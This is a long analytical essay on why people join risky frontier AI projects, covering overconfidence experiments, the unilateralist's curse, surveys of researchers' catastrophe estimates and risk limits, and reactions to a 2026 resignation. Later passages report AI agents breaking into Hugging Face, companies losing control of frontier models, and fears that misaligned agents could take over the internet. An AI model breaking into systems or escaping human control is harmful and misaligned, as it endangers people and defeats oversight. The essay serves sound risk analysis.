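Camerer and Lovallo included women in only two of their eight sessions. Danková and Servátka recruited 59 men and 59 women, replaced the puzzles with mazes and otherwise kept closely to the original design. The overall difference in profit between chance and skill rounds shrank to about $3 and was not statistically significant. Excluding the first two sessions, in which the capacities came in different orders, raised the difference to about $4, but the evidence was still weak (p = 0.084).

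The invitation that mentioned skill did not lead to more entry either. Women who responded to it entered less often than women who had received the ordinary invitation. Danková and Servátka think this was rational, because these women did worse on the sports quiz than the men. They found no effect of skill or of the invitation, and no difference between men and women, in a second experiment where players added up numbers instead.

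Women's presence may not explain the whole change, because the New Zealand players also entered less often in the chance rounds and so probably differed from the original players in other ways. The original result was also less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests. The test behind that figure treats every round as a separate observation, although the same dozen or so people made the decisions in all 24 rounds of a session. The method still separates beliefs from risk appetite, but how much overconfidence it finds seems to depend a good deal on who plays and what they have to do.

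In experiments published in 2007, Don Moore, Daylian Cain and other colleagues varied how hard the task was. According to *Overconfidence*, a chapter of an online book on behavioural economics, too many people entered in one of these experiments when the industry looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked hard.

This happens because people misjudge others' performance more than their own. On an easy task, they underestimate how well they will do but underestimate others even more, so they think they are better than average. On a hard task, they overestimate themselves but overestimate others even more, so they think they are worse than average.

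Whether an AI system causes a catastrophe depends on how well its builders do in absolute terms, not on how they rank against other builders. People overestimate their absolute performance on hard tasks, and making advanced AI safe is presumably a hard task, so its difficulty may not make engineers modest enough to stay away. An engineer could think that a rival company has better safety researchers than her own and still put the risk from her own company's work far too low. *Market Entry Decisions* (2008) reports an experiment in which 96 people played 24 rounds. Its entrants seem to have overestimated their own performance and not just their rank, which also suggests that absolute confidence matters.

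### Optimism among real founders

In a survey of 2,994 American entrepreneurs that Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg published in 1988, 81% put their own firm's chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% rated the chances of similar businesses that highly. Some of these founders may have been right about their own firms, but the gap is hard to explain unless many of them overestimated their chances.

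People with such confidence are also more likely to start a firm. *I think I can, I think I can* used population surveys from 18 countries and found that the best predictor of starting a business was whether people believed they had the necessary skills, knowledge and ability. Founders may have been right about their ability, but in countries where new founders were more confident, their businesses were less likely to survive, which fits misplaced confidence better. But a comparison of 18 countries is weak evidence about individuals, and fiercer competition in some countries could also shorten the life of firms there.

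Founders' earnings offer another way to distinguish optimism from risk appetite. If founders are merely less risk-averse than their employees, they should still earn more on average, because even a mildly risk-averse person wants some reward for giving up a safe wage. Founders in Kihlstrom and Laffont's model earn this reward, but real founders seem to earn comparatively little. De Meza and Southey (1996) argued that optimism explains both why people start firms and why they earn little, because those who overrate their prospects start firms and are then disappointed. Bernardo and Welch (2001) and Dawson and colleagues (2014) made similar arguments. Risk tolerance does not explain low earnings well, but low earnings do not prove that founders are optimistic, because some people will accept less money to be their own boss.

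Optimism and risk tolerance also affect the economy differently. Founders who tolerate risk are useful because they bear risk that their employees would otherwise face. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Occupational Choice under Optimistic Beliefs* models how people choose between founding a firm and working for one. In the model, optimism increases the number of founders, puts some people in the wrong occupation, raises the price of firms' inputs and leaves the founders worse off.

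### Optimistic joiners from an unbiased group

People in general need not be overconfident, and even those attracted to risky projects need not have a flaw in their thinking.

Suppose five engineers are considering a project whose true risk of catastrophe is 10%. They estimate the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, so their average estimate is correct. Each will join only if they estimate the risk at 6% or less. Only the first two join, and their average estimate is 3.5%, about a third of the true risk. Their average is low because only people who underestimated the risk joined, even though none of the five was wishful or careless.

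Now imagine five others who all correctly estimate the risk at 10%, but whose limits are 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 20%. Again two join, knowing the risk and accepting it. If someone proved to both projects that the risk was 10%, the first would lose all its staff and the second would lose nobody.

In the first group, a stricter limit makes the joiners more optimistic. If the five shared a limit of 16%, four of them would join and their average estimate would be 8%, close to the truth. People who would never knowingly run a large risk can therefore end up in a company whose average estimate is badly wrong, because only a very low estimate would have persuaded them to join.

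The joiners can be too optimistic even if the group as a whole is too pessimistic. If every estimate in the first group were three percentage points higher, the average would be 13%, but one engineer would still join, and she would put the risk at 5%. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* makes the same point about business. In its model, imperfect judgement inevitably leads too many people to start firms, even if every potential founder is underconfident, and those who start one are more confident as a group than those who don't.

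The same thing happens when people choose between projects. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) argues that someone who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than to have underestimated them. Suppose that Ada wants to work for the safest AI company, and that every company carries a 10% risk. Her estimate for each is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. If there is only one company, her estimate is right on average. If there are two, there is a 75% chance that she puts at least one of them at 5%, so her estimate for the company she chooses is 7.5% on average. With four companies, that average falls to about 5.6%.

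Her friends go through the same process and may choose other companies. Each will think they picked the safest one and that the others are too optimistic about theirs.

Van den Steen calls these people rational because they reason correctly from their initial beliefs, though those beliefs differ from person to person. If Ada regarded her estimates as rough measurements, she would realise that the lowest of the four is probably too low and correct for it. But she will see nothing to correct if she is convinced that one company's approach is sound. How far the argument applies to AI therefore depends on whether people treat disagreement about the risk as a sign that they might be wrong.

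Experience may not correct their overconfidence. Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, showed that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, and that this hinders learning. A founder who thought her firm had an 80% chance of success will see its failure as bad luck, even if the true chance was 50%.

Other people's projects can mislead her too, because she mostly sees the ones that somebody thought worth carrying out. In the model from Jehiel (2018), *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, investors who learn only from such projects become too optimistic and invest too much. Adding fully rational investors to the market makes the others even more optimistic.

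### When one actor is enough

The two optimists among the five engineers might not get far if the project needed all five, but the danger is greater when any one of them could go ahead alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this situation. In one of its examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles.

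In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the probability that one actor wrongly sees a harmful initiative as a good one, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead about 16% of the time. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty. It rises because the highest estimate determines whether anyone goes ahead, and that estimate tends to get further from the truth as the number of actors grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer.

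The curse requires that each actor can go ahead whatever the others think, and that each relies on their own judgement. It doesn't require selfishness, biased estimates or an irreversible action, although it does more damage when the action is irreversible. The model also assumes that the actors' errors are independent and that the result is the same whoever acts. Neither assumption fits frontier AI companies perfectly. Their researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If ten companies all make the same mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is no higher than it would be with a single company. Many of the companies also believe that it matters a great deal who builds the technology first.

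The case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how someone can go ahead with a project without thinking it safe. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He considered the idea a threat to mankind and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Bostrom and his co-authors credit him with setting off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. As he saw it, his mistake was largely that he had been too pessimistic about the baseline risk, meaning what would happen if he did nothing.

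Actors who agree on every fact can produce the same pattern if they differ in how much risk they will accept. If twenty companies all put the risk at 10%, the project goes ahead if even one of them will accept more than that, which becomes more likely as the number of companies grows. The most risk-tolerant actor then decides, rather than the most optimistic one. Bostrom and colleagues leave this case out because everyone in their model wants the same thing and disagrees only about whether the initiative would achieve it.

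### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not be enough, since people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself.

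Actors who cannot talk to each other can correct their own estimates by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, since only then does their own decision make a difference. Careful bidders at auctions make a similar correction, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the prize the most. In one version of the model, where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, the size of the typical error. Few people could calculate these thresholds for a real decision.

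Under the remaining approach, people keep their opinions but don't act on them alone. They can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

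Holding a vote means deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. Among the five engineers with a shared limit of 6%, the two who joined would vote two to none in favour, but all five would vote three to two against.

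A vote can also restrain an actor with an unusually high limit on acceptable risk, which sharing evidence cannot do. If the twenty companies already agree that the risk is 10%, they have no more evidence to share.

### Objections from history and from institutions

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that conformity has a drawback, since a good deal of progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of those with access to the documents presumably thought they should stay secret, so following an imagined vote among them would have meant keeping quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, bases its case against the principle of conformity on this drawback.

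Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so hostile to independent thinking that the curse pushed them in the right direction. Both replies are plausible but hard to test. The objection is also weaker for catastrophes than for most other things, because a long record of useful defiance is weak evidence about a project that could end in extinction.

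Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if she is the most optimistic of many chemists, because later trials exist to catch her mistakes. Markets likewise benefit from founders who are probably wrong about their prospects. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, which lack such checks, and he thought future AI would belong to all three.

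## Surveys of AI researchers and of national security experts

Camerer and Lovallo could separate confidence from risk appetite because the same players made many decisions, some in rounds that depended on skill and others in rounds that depended on chance. No experiment can repeat a catastrophe this way, so the practical alternative is to ask people how likely they think it is, as Manski recommended. Several teams have asked thousands of AI researchers about the dangers of their field, but almost none asked how much risk the researchers would accept. Most of this evidence therefore concerns low-estimate selection.

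### A median of 5%

The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field repeatedly since 2016. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 researchers, found through major conferences and journals, for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but opinions varied widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

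Under the joining rule, someone who works on the most advanced systems, estimates the risk at 5%, and regards staying out as safe must have a limit above 5%. That person counts the loss from catastrophe as less than 19 times the gain from success. But most of the 2,778 respondents were not building such systems, so we can infer little about anyone's limit from the median.

The figure has also drawn criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to participate. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in an existential threat.

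Refusals like his are a form of selection too. About one in seven of those invited took part, and half of these gave an estimate of 5% or more. If everyone who stayed away would have given less than 5%, about 7% of all those invited held an estimate that high. If they would all have given 5% or more, the share was about 93%. Neither extreme is plausible, and many people presumably ignored the email, but we can't tell from the response rate alone where the true share lies between them.

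The form of the question also affects the answers. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the AI Impacts question more broadly. It argues that the question treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are.

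A study of selection needs only the difference between the answers of people who build AI and those of people who don't, so a question that raises everyone's answers by the same factor would do it less harm. But researchers have to ask both groups the same question. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published on AI, so its median can't show whether people who avoided the field would have given higher estimates.

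### Familiarity with safety research

Field's own survey is much smaller, but it compares groups. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

Participants rated their familiarity with four AI safety terms and four machine learning terms, then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

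| Average agreement (1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as low-estimate selection would predict. But the gap was 0.3 points, and chance would often produce a gap at least that large in groups this small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 and the industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, so the groups probably had seven and fourteen people. The industry group was, however, a little less confident than the academics that people can always turn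 AI off.

Field's main finding is that the participants who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. One of the four safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the idea better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Another term was scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

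Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If so, some people enter the field with low estimates because they have never come across the arguments for higher ones. But the correlation could also arise because worried people seek out the literature. Or another belief could explain both, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to worry or read about it.

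Combining safety researchers with other respondents could by itself produce much of the correlation. Suppose that safety researchers make up 9% of a sample, that they score two standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity and one and a half lower on "risks are overstated", and that familiarity is unrelated to concern within each group. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2. It would show only that safety researchers know their field's vocabulary and take AI safety seriously.

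Field also ran an experiment to test for a causal effect. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about advanced technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect, and five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years of familiarity with a subject.

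Field also asked when people should build AGI, a question closely related to the decision to join a project. Respondents who wanted it sooner also tended to think the risks were overstated, and this correlation was among the strongest in the data. It suggests that different risk estimates account for a good part of the disagreement about speed. People who want AGI soon could also persuade themselves that it is safe, which would produce the same correlation. Field did not ask respondents how much risk they would accept, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from risk appetite.

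### Greatest worries and expected benefits

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses from people in at least 92 countries. The team chose not to ask for probabilities. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories.

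Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. The share for existential risk depends somewhat on how the coders defined the categories, because they counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could fall into up to three categories.

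More than 3% of researchers may think an existential catastrophe is likely enough to matter, because the London survey asked for only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance and is certain that AI will flood elections with lies may well name the lies. Every AI Impacts respondent could have estimated the risk at 5% or more and named something else in the London survey. Another researcher might put extinction at 0.1% and still name it, because nothing else would be as bad.

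How worried people are depends on how likely they think something is and on how much they would mind it. Like a choice of job, a ranking of worries therefore has the drawback of mixing beliefs with preferences. The London team's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published by Responsible AI UK, says the answers are valuable for what they reveal about perceptions of risk, not as predictions. The headline's answer, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, since 77% of Field's sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

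The London survey is more useful for comparing researchers with the public, because O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. When asked how AI could harm people's lives, both groups gave the same top three answers, which were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about the benefits. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of the researchers. And 28% of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers.

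If the same holds for catastrophes, AI researchers differ from other people more in how much good they expect from AI than in how much harm. That would raise U_good in the formula for the acceptable limit, and so raise the limit, even for someone who dislikes gambling. In a third survey, Luye Bao and colleagues similarly found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. Seeing both is roughly Ben's position. However, these questions were mostly about everyday harms such as fraud, and the London comparison was between researchers worldwide and the public of one country.

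About half of the researchers in the London survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is hard to explain by risk estimates alone, which should have made the more worried group prefer to go slower. These researchers may expect larger gains from AGI, or they may see little point in delaying something they consider inevitable. The ones who named existential risk or alignment could also be different people from the ones who wanted speed, since 95% of the group named some other worry.

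### Company researchers and the wish to slow down

Researchers in companies agreed more often than those in universities and the public sector that the public worries too much about AI risks. They were also more likely than other researchers to worry most about hype (7% against 4%) and about jobs (9% against 7%). The first difference fits low-estimate selection, but it could also arise if company researchers adopted their colleagues' opinions after they were hired, or were defending their employer. Frontier AI companies employ only a small part of the researchers in industry, so even a clear difference between sectors would be weak evidence about the staff of those companies.

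In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Concern therefore extends well beyond a few campaigners, but we can't infer anyone's risk estimate from this result. A researcher with an estimate of 3% and Ada's limit of 2% would want to stop, and so would one with an estimate of 25% and Ben's limit of 20%. Someone whose estimate is below their limit may also want to slow down if they think a delay would make the technology safer with few drawbacks.

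Wanting everyone to slow down doesn't stop some people from working at frontier AI companies either. In July 2026, 1,386 of these companies' employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the American government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The statement doesn't include a risk estimate or a limit on acceptable risk.

### Selection among safety specialists

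Selection works in the opposite direction among people who work on AI safety, because anyone who puts the risk at 0.01% has little reason to spend a career reducing it. In February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another group of forecasters, roughly junior AI professionals whose views are common in the safety community. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI that generally outperforms people would lead to something as bad as extinction.

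These specialists have probably thought harder about the question than most people, but their average isn't a neutral measure of the risk either. Of the five engineers who estimated the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, the two with the lowest estimates joined the project, and their average was 3.5%. If the two with the highest estimates went into safety research, their average would be 16.5%. The builders' average would then be 6.5 percentage points below the true risk of 10%, but 13 points below the safety specialists' average. Measuring the builders' optimism against the specialists' average would make it look twice as large as it is.

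A better comparison group would be people with the same skills who took up neither kind of work.

### A survey that asked for both numbers

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked the same people both how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is acceptable. They wrote *AI and the Future of National Security* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligent AI unless scientists broadly agree that it is safe, supported the work.

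The team invited 350 people through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each $150. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the survey. They were national security experts rather than AI builders. Most were current or former American officials and military officers, and the rest were academics and technical specialists who work on security. Overall, 87% had served in the American government. The team did not try to make the sample representative, and they acknowledge that it probably contains too many people who already consider AI an important policy issue.

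For the risk estimate, respondents gave the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The most common answers were between 1% and 5%, and 26% of respondents said 10% or more. They were much more pessimistic about control, with 87% seeing at least a 10% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Evidently many of them think people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths, so asking the same people about "losing control" would have produced much higher risk estimates.

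Respondents gave the highest chance of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate for the wealth and strategic power that leadership in AI might bring.

| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | about 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or more | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

The second row is the remainder after subtracting the other answers. Although the respondents share a profession and a country, some would accept at least twenty times as much risk as others. Accepting a 5% chance of an event that kills 10 million people means accepting half a million deaths on average.

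Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their own limit, nine (16%) in the same range, and 22 (39%) in a lower range.

The 34 people who placed the risk at or above the level they find acceptable are 61% of those who answered both questions, but only 31% of everyone surveyed. In their foreword, the think tank's leaders call them a majority of respondents. Nine of the 34 gave answers in the same range to both questions, so they could be on either side of their limit. The other 25 were clearly above it. They are fewer than half of those who answered both questions, although a heading in the appendix calls them "most experts". People who would not name a limit may also differ from those who did, perhaps because they reject trading lives for economic benefits.

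Someone whose risk estimate exceeds their limit may still want their country to continue. An official might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and set a limit of 5%, but believe the risk would be 8% even if America held back, because other countries would continue. American leadership would then add two percentage points, which is well within the limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the total risk but not the risk if America held back, so they cannot tell this official apart from one who thinks holding back would be safe.

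The survey's timing probably affected the answers too. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that the recent cybersecurity incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models all happened after the survey closed and would have influenced the results.

Despite these problems, this is the only one of the surveys to show that acceptable limits vary a great deal even among people who do similar work. Risk-appetite selection therefore has plenty of variation to act on. If a project recruited from these 56 people by the joining rule, the 22 with estimates below their limits would join and the 25 with estimates above their limits would stay out. The 22 could be people like Ada or people like Ben. Comparing their estimates and limits with everyone else's would be enough to tell which.

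### Compton's limit

The survey was part of the AI Risk Barometer, a project modeled on a decision the American physicist Arthur Compton faced in 1942. The foreword describes how Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether to go ahead. The think tank wanted to find a "Compton Constant" for AI, meaning the way policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits.

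In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller and other physicists working with Robert Oppenheimer seriously considered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and burn up the planet. Arthur Compton, who oversaw that part of the work, wrote in his 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest* that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations firmly showed that this could not happen.

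The famous number comes from an account of an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been above a limit of about three in a million (0.0003%), and that the calculated estimate was slightly below it. Someone with that limit treats the loss as more than 300,000 times as large as the gain.

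Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, rejected this story. He wrote in 1976 that igniting the atmosphere was impossible and that probabilities had nothing to do with it. The technical report that Teller and two colleagues completed in 1946 partly supports him. They compared the energy a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and calculated a margin of safety rather than a probability. But they thought further work was desirable, so they were not entirely certain.

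If Buck was right, the estimated risk was just below Compton's limit, and a slightly higher estimate would have ended the project. The physicists went ahead because they thought there was no danger, if Bethe was right, and anyone willing to accept any risk at all would have done the same. Buck's figure dates from 17 years after the decision, when everyone knew the air had not caught fire. Compton's own memoir, with its demand for a firm conclusion, fits Bethe's account better than it fits a decision to accept a three-in-a-million risk.

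A category such as "below 1%" can also hide large differences in the risk people would accept. It could include one person with Compton's reported limit and another who would accept a 0.9% risk, which is 3,000 times as high.

### A survey design for AI companies

To separate the two kinds of selection, researchers would have to ask both the staff of frontier AI companies and people with similar skills who never joined one for their estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept. The best comparison would be with people who turned down an offer or decided not to apply, because the companies did not reject them.

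Each respondent would estimate the probability of the same precisely defined catastrophe twice, once if the project goes ahead with them and once if they stay out. The second estimate is the baseline risk. They would then give the highest risk they would accept for a fixed gain, such as a doubling of living standards, and for the gain they actually expect. If staff had higher limits only for the gain they expect, the cause would be their hopes for the technology rather than their attitude to risk.

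The order of the questions should be random, because a respondent who has just said that her work carries a 15% risk of catastrophe may feel obliged to say that she would accept a risk of up to 20%. The answers would have to be anonymous, and the scale would need fine steps below 1%.

Under the joining rule, if both risk estimates and risk limits vary in the population, staff will differ from outsiders in both, and more in whichever varies more. Suppose the typical estimate and the typical limit among all qualified people are both 5%, and the two are unrelated. If estimates typically differ from 5% by a factor of four in either direction, and limits by a factor of two, staff will differ from outsiders mainly in having lower estimates. If limits vary more, the main difference will be that staff have higher limits.

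| | Typical estimate | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| All qualified people | 5% | 5% |
| Those who join, if estimates vary more | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Those who join, if limits vary more | 3.9% | 13.4% |

These figures are geometric means, and they assume that both numbers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the shift in each number is proportional to the square of its spread, so doubling the spread quadruples the shift. A survey of qualified people who have not yet chosen a career could therefore help predict which kind of selection to expect.

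Because people may change their minds after they join, the researchers would also have to survey them before they start work and again a few years later.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of this kind. An AI company could easily start one, since it already knows who accepted its offers and who refused them. However, candidates might hesitate to tell a prospective employer how likely they think the company is to cause a catastrophe. A university or government institute would probably get franker answers.

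## OpenAI and Anthropic after the resignation of September 2026

Without such a survey, the best evidence about the staff of frontier AI companies is what they say and do. When a researcher resigned in September 2026, several of his colleagues replied to him in public, which produced an unusual amount of this evidence within a few days.

### Coxon's two explanations

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for taking safety seriously. On 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human intelligence. The post had more than 100 million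 views within days.

Coxon also tried to explain why people who fear this technology keep building it. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, but believed that no one else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

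The word "gambling" suggests a high risk appetite, but neither of Coxon's explanations requires one. His explanation for OpenAI is closest to a low risk estimate, although an engineer who hasn't internalized the stakes might also say 10% when asked and never think about what that means. His explanation for Anthropic is a belief about baseline risk.

Coxon's account is one man's testimony about his colleagues' motives. He heard what they said in private, and he reported that many executives and senior researchers were more afraid than they sounded in the press. But he spent only four months at Anthropic, and he left OpenAI before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which may have changed minds at OpenAI. People also usually explain their own choices in a flattering way, and "we have to do it because the others are worse" sounds better than "we want to be first". Coxon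 may therefore have accurately reported what his colleagues told him and still been wrong about why they stayed.

### Replies from colleagues and companies

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the same post, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

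Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

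All three work on safety, a field that attracts people with high risk estimates. Their replies are good evidence that some of Anthropic's safety staff are sincerely worried, but weaker evidence about the engineers who train the models, a group that included Coxon until he left.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered a request for comment, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

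### The leaders' own estimates

Hubinger's figure shocked many readers, but better-known people had been giving similar estimates for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several. LeCun's estimate is at the other extreme.

| Person | Position | Stated risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Former chief AI scientist at Meta | Below 0.01% | AI catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment lead at Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade | AI kills all humans |
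| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX, which develops AI | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |

Amodei gave his figure in 2025, and it covers more than extinction, so it does not show that he is more pessimistic than Hubinger.

If staying out were safe, Hubinger's limit would have to be above 10%, so he would be counting the loss from catastrophe as less than nine times the gain from success. Amodei would be counting it as less than three times the gain. Both would resemble Ben. We can infer almost nothing about LeCun's limit from his estimate, as with Ada.

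### Requests for a slower pace

In July, some of the same people had already asked the American government for help with slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort, because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It had 1,171 signatories when it came out and eventually 1,386. Company leaders also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

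On the weekend after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable but similarly misaligned group of agents could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

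Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The proposal did not require companies to stop training models.

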